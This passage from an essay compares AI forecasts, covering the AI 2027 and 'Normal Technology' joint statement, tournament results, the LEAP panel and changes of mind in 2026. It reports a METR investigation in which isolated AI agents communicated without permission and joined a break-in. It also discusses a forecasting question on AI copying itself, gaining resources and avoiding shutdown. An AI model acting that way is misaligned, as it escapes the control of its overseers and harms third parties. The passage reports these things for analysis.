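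At first, each side mostly explained why the other was wrong. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply from the AI 2027 side, disputed six theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage its risks by controlling it, without solving alignment. In September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained why a middle ground was hard to find and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand the other.

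In July, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at CSET and looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they couldn't find any. Christiano and Yudkowsky had similar difficulty in 2021. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher at the workshop, then brought the two groups together to write a joint statement, which Asterisk published in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

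Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they can do faster and more cheaply. The two groups agreed on 11 points, including these:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
- If people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal.
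- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- Nobody has solved alignment, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

They also supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

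The main remaining difference was about how strong AGI could come about. The AI 2027 group expected it to follow from the automation of AI research inside companies. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could develop strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit the pace. They also thought other ways of controlling AI could help manage its impact even if alignment remained unsolved, while the AI 2027 group expected those methods to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

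The statement does well on the recognition test because both sides wrote it. It also comes close to a conditional forecast, since both sides expect upheaval if strong AGI arrives soon. Their dispute therefore resembles Ana and Ben's first one, about whether anyone will build such a system, whereas the economists' dispute resembled Ana and Ben's second.

The definitions explain much of this contrast. Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, so disagreement about how quickly people would adopt AI counted as disagreement about its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. An AI that still needed years of practice in real workplaces would not qualify, so many of the obstacles they expect come before strong AGI, and disagreement about those obstacles counts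 as disagreement about when it will arrive. The same two people could therefore appear to have a different crux in each study without changing their views.

Some of the agreement is also loose. All five thought it *possible* that AI would outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Someone who gives such an event a 20% chance can sign the same sentence as someone who gives it 80%. Numerical forecasts would have shown whether the two groups really expected the same near future or had only found wording that both could accept. The five did say they were working on measures to help tell early on which of their two futures was coming.

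### What they wrote afterwards

Both sides kept their positions and continued to focus on the automation of AI research. In the July conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintained that the normal-technology view is correct unless something breaks the trend, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan said people should take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

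Kokotajlo debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026, and they agreed on much more than their host had expected (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mainly about whether, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Kokotajlo had apparently become more confident of an early date since the joint statement, in which his median for strong AGI was 2030.

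Kokotajlo and Erdil didn't consider the difference between 20% and 50% very large, and thought a serious plan was needed at either number. Their second crux was how well AIs would treat people if they far outnumbered and outthought them, and whether the mostly good behavior of current AIs is evidence about that. An intelligence explosion would settle their first disagreement but not this one, which may well matter more for the chance of catastrophe.

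Other writers in 2026 tried to describe the common ground on their own. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) considers the predictions that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. Each prediction includes both a direction for AI and a claim about speed and scale, so a skeptic can accept the direction and still doubt the timetable. Some disputes that seem to be about whether something will happen would then be about when.

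*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker et al., 2026) looks for agreement about goals instead. It argues that humanity can realize AI's benefits only if people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. A skeptic and a concerned researcher could probably both accept these aims. But unlike the *Asterisk* statement, the proposal comes from a single team, so the opposing camps have not yet confirmed that it describes what they share.

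## Did the disagreement last? Forecasts checked against events, 2022–2026

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published its scoring that September, along with a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than either group expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages), and AI won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

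| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results support the experts' view of AI progress, but they are closer to one surprise than to four, because the rapid improvement of language models explains them all. A single surprise of this size would be about three times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65, but that calculation assumes the results are independent.

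The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only about AI. Some of their success with AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology.

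Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. This kind of test favors skeptics, who tend to expect continuity, but it can't show how accurate they would be if AI brought a sharp break with the past.

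The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A few years of results therefore didn't show which camp to trust. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the accuracy scores also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and foreseeing the progress in AI would have improved a forecaster's overall score only slightly. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but there were too few of them to identify skill reliably.

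The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Forecasts made since the tournament

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a much larger group every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress.

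The panelists have also tended to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this was only five of 15 problems, and the previous best models had solved three between them, so the improvement was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

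Another question used a measure from METR, the evaluation group. It is the length of software task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey had closed.

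AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions of which mathematicians had solved one. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, found with the company's AI, Claude.

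In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same order of accuracy in a wider comparison of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

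### Where the questions for 2030 stand

The 2023 adversarial collaboration asked participants about events that could happen by 2030 and what they would think if those events happened. We can check which events have happened so far and compare them with these answers. The table gives each group's median answers to five of the questions that recent events bear on.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
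|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | Concerned | 10% | 20% | 23.75% |
| | Skeptics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Concerned | 65% | 25% | 16% |
| | Skeptics | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | Concerned | 80% | 21% | 21% |
| | Skeptics | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | Concerned | 33% | 26% | 21% |
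| | Skeptics | 19% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.78% |
| | Skeptics | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

**Mathematics.** The question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. An AI had to be "responsible" for a solution, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined to mean that someone had identified the key pieces by prompting the AI. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof therefore appears to meet the conditions, although a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy makes the official decision.

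This result doesn't favor the concerned group, because the median skeptic had given it twice the probability that the median concerned participant did. Neither group expected it to change their risk estimates much. The concerned group's median estimate would be slightly lower with such a proof than without one, and the skeptics' would be slightly higher. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, the two groups should remain about 20 percentage points apart after the proof.

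**Coding.** The question is whether AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and "reliably" and "bug-free" are hard to judge. One version of the Riemann proof runs to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so AI has written far more than 10,000 correct lines in at least one special case. But ordinary software rarely has a complete specification to check it against. METR's May 2026 figure, an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person about three hours, also falls well short of reliability on a program of this size, though later models are stronger. The answer looks close to yes but is not clearly there. A yes would probably worry the concerned group more without changing the skeptics' views, so the gap between them would grow.

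**Required testing.** In December 2026, Reuters reported that six large companies had agreed that year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. These commitments are voluntary, made under an agreement with the White House, so they don't meet the forecasting question's condition of a regulation that requires testing before deployment. The two groups' forecasts were 80% and 10%, so the outcome by 2030 will show which group better understood American politics. It won't help settle their dispute over catastrophe, because the median person in each group would not change their risk forecast either way.

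**Forecasting.** The 2023 question compares one AI system with the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions, half of which lack the data for an easy base rate. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI forecasters already equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports results slightly less favorable to AI from the forecasting website Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been about 20 points. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI, and the 2023 question requires a single system to beat a team.

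Skeptics may find this one harder to dismiss than the mathematics because it concerns their own skill. Their median forecast of the risk would double, from 0.10% to 0.20%, but would still be far below the concerned group's 26%.

**Evaluators' findings.** This was the best question for narrowing the gap. Its criteria are demanding, because evaluators must establish all three abilities in real conditions or a close simulation.

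METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident at OpenAI found that hundreds of supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated without permission and joined a break-in at another company. But breaking out of a test is different from surviving independently, and an evaluator could report a breakout without having established all three abilities. In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models had posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July, mainly because their capabilities were limited. That assessment is hard to reconcile with a yes on this question.

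The incident also illustrates a problem with the wording of cruxes. Concerned participants had disagreed about whether a positive finding would be alarming or reassuring. Someone could reasonably be both alarmed and reassured by the events of 2026, and the participants' forecasts can't be used to determine which incidents short of the full finding should count.

It is harder to tell whether the participants have changed their minds as they predicted. Their conditional forecasts date from 2023, and a proper test would ask the same 22 people the main question again, ideally before reminding them of their earlier answers. Eight of the superforecasters took part again in the later work on conditional trees, and their average estimate of extinction risk rose. But one person accounted for most of the rise, and it came well before the results described here.

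### Closer agreement about timing

The expert panel is better for measuring change over time, because many of its members have answered the same question twice. The question uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists gave a probability for each level AI might reach by 2040, and the institute calculated an average from those probabilities.

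| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts narrowed by about half in nine months. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose level 7, a "technology of the decade", as the most likely. By 2026, they most often chose level 8, a "technology of the century". Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, about 15% raised their expected level by more than one point, but 11% lowered it by more than one.

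On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Superforecasters' median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Their median date for AGI is 2047, compared with 2050 for experts.

Those AGI dates assume that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100, which both groups consider 80% likely. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not once the conditional probability passes 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different people, but it suggests a later expert forecast than the 2050 date implies.

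These dates aren't directly comparable with the tournament's because the milestones differ. In 2022 the experts expected an AI with a long list of advanced abilities by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. LEAP's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. So although the superforecasters' date is 13 years earlier in LEAP and the experts' is four years later, these differences don't show how far either group changed its forecast.

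The experts also differ. The tournament's small group of AI experts came largely through professional networks, while LEAP sought the prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. Differences between the two groups' forecasts can easily be mistaken for a change in what experts believe.

### A question that two different views can answer alike

LEAP also has a wording problem. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A commenter on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, objected that the answers didn't reveal probabilities.

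The objection matters for anyone studying disagreement because the survey could record two people as agreeing when they expect different futures. Suppose Ana is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Ben thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 30%, even though Ana rules out the rapid progress that Ben considers quite possible.

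The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The original format lets organizers reward accurate answers without deciding for themselves which scenario came true. They can also use the answers to estimate how likely a randomly chosen panelist is to pick each scenario. That estimate is useful for some purposes, but it mixes uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about other people's opinions.

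Critics also thought that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress, so people who expected AI to stall had no natural choice. They could still pick "slow", because panelists only had to choose the best match, but a survey with a lower option might have shown more disagreement among skeptics.

### Disagreement about danger

People can agree that AI will be important without agreeing that it will be dangerous. The superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact the most, yet in the spring 2026 survey 70% of them expected its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

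A survey a few weeks later asked about harm directly. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts on this question, so they are not generally complacent. But the tournament's dispute was largely about events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. Someone can expect a fatal accident in a power grid without expecting anything on that scale.

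For the larger catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. It later cited the experts' forecasts in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) without naming a scenario. The table shows these medians beside those from 2022.

| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
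| Experts in 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts in 2026, no scenario named | 0.3% | 2% | Not given |
| AI experts in 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters in 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The third row lies about a quarter of the way from the slow forecast to the rapid one for both 2030 and 2050. If the same were true for 2100, the experts' overall forecast would be about 4%, a third of what the tournament's AI experts forecast. LEAP's experts may never have been as worried as the people who volunteered for a tournament on existential risk, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become calmer.

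The institute's summary of the 2026 survey gives these medians for experts but not for superforecasters, so it can't show whether the gap seen in the tournament has closed. Even if the two medians were similar, the original disagreement could have survived. The concerned participants in 2023 put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 20%, and a typical LEAP expert is not one of them. If LEAP's experts include both camps, the dispute is now partly among those experts, and comparing their median with the superforecasters' would miss it. Murphy and colleagues found that, across the panel's first three surveys, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

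The median expert on the panel attributes about 30% of all the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is slow, and about 67% if it is rapid. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of the world's people. Carlsmith and Soares had argued about much the same thing in their letters several years earlier.

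### Public changes of mind in 2026

Some people have said openly that events changed their views. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if current trends continued. Todd also argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which many readers dismissed as hype. By October 2026 Todd had concluded that the estimates were too low. Unlike most people who revise their opinions, Todd had put the estimates in writing, so readers can check them.

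de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a sharper reversal. A year earlier the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and doubted that they could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge. Their solutions to open problems in mathematics removed that doubt, and AI forecasters climbed the rankings in competitions. De Neufville has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, so this isn't a disinterested verdict, but the competition results support it.

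Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, also changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

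The 2023 participants predicted that a famous proof would hardly affect their forecasts, while Patel took progress in mathematics as evidence about AI research in general. These views are compatible because the participants were forecasting catastrophe and Patel was forecasting AI's abilities. A person could accept all of Patel's dates and still think, as many skeptics do, that a very capable AI would have no reason to kill everyone.

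Erdil was not persuaded that such rapid change is near, and two weeks after Patel's essay still gave 2040 as the median date for the full automation of work. People who change their minds are more likely to write about it than people who don't, so we can't tell from a few essays how common such changes are. About three-quarters of the panelists who answered twice stayed within one level of their original forecast of AI's impact.
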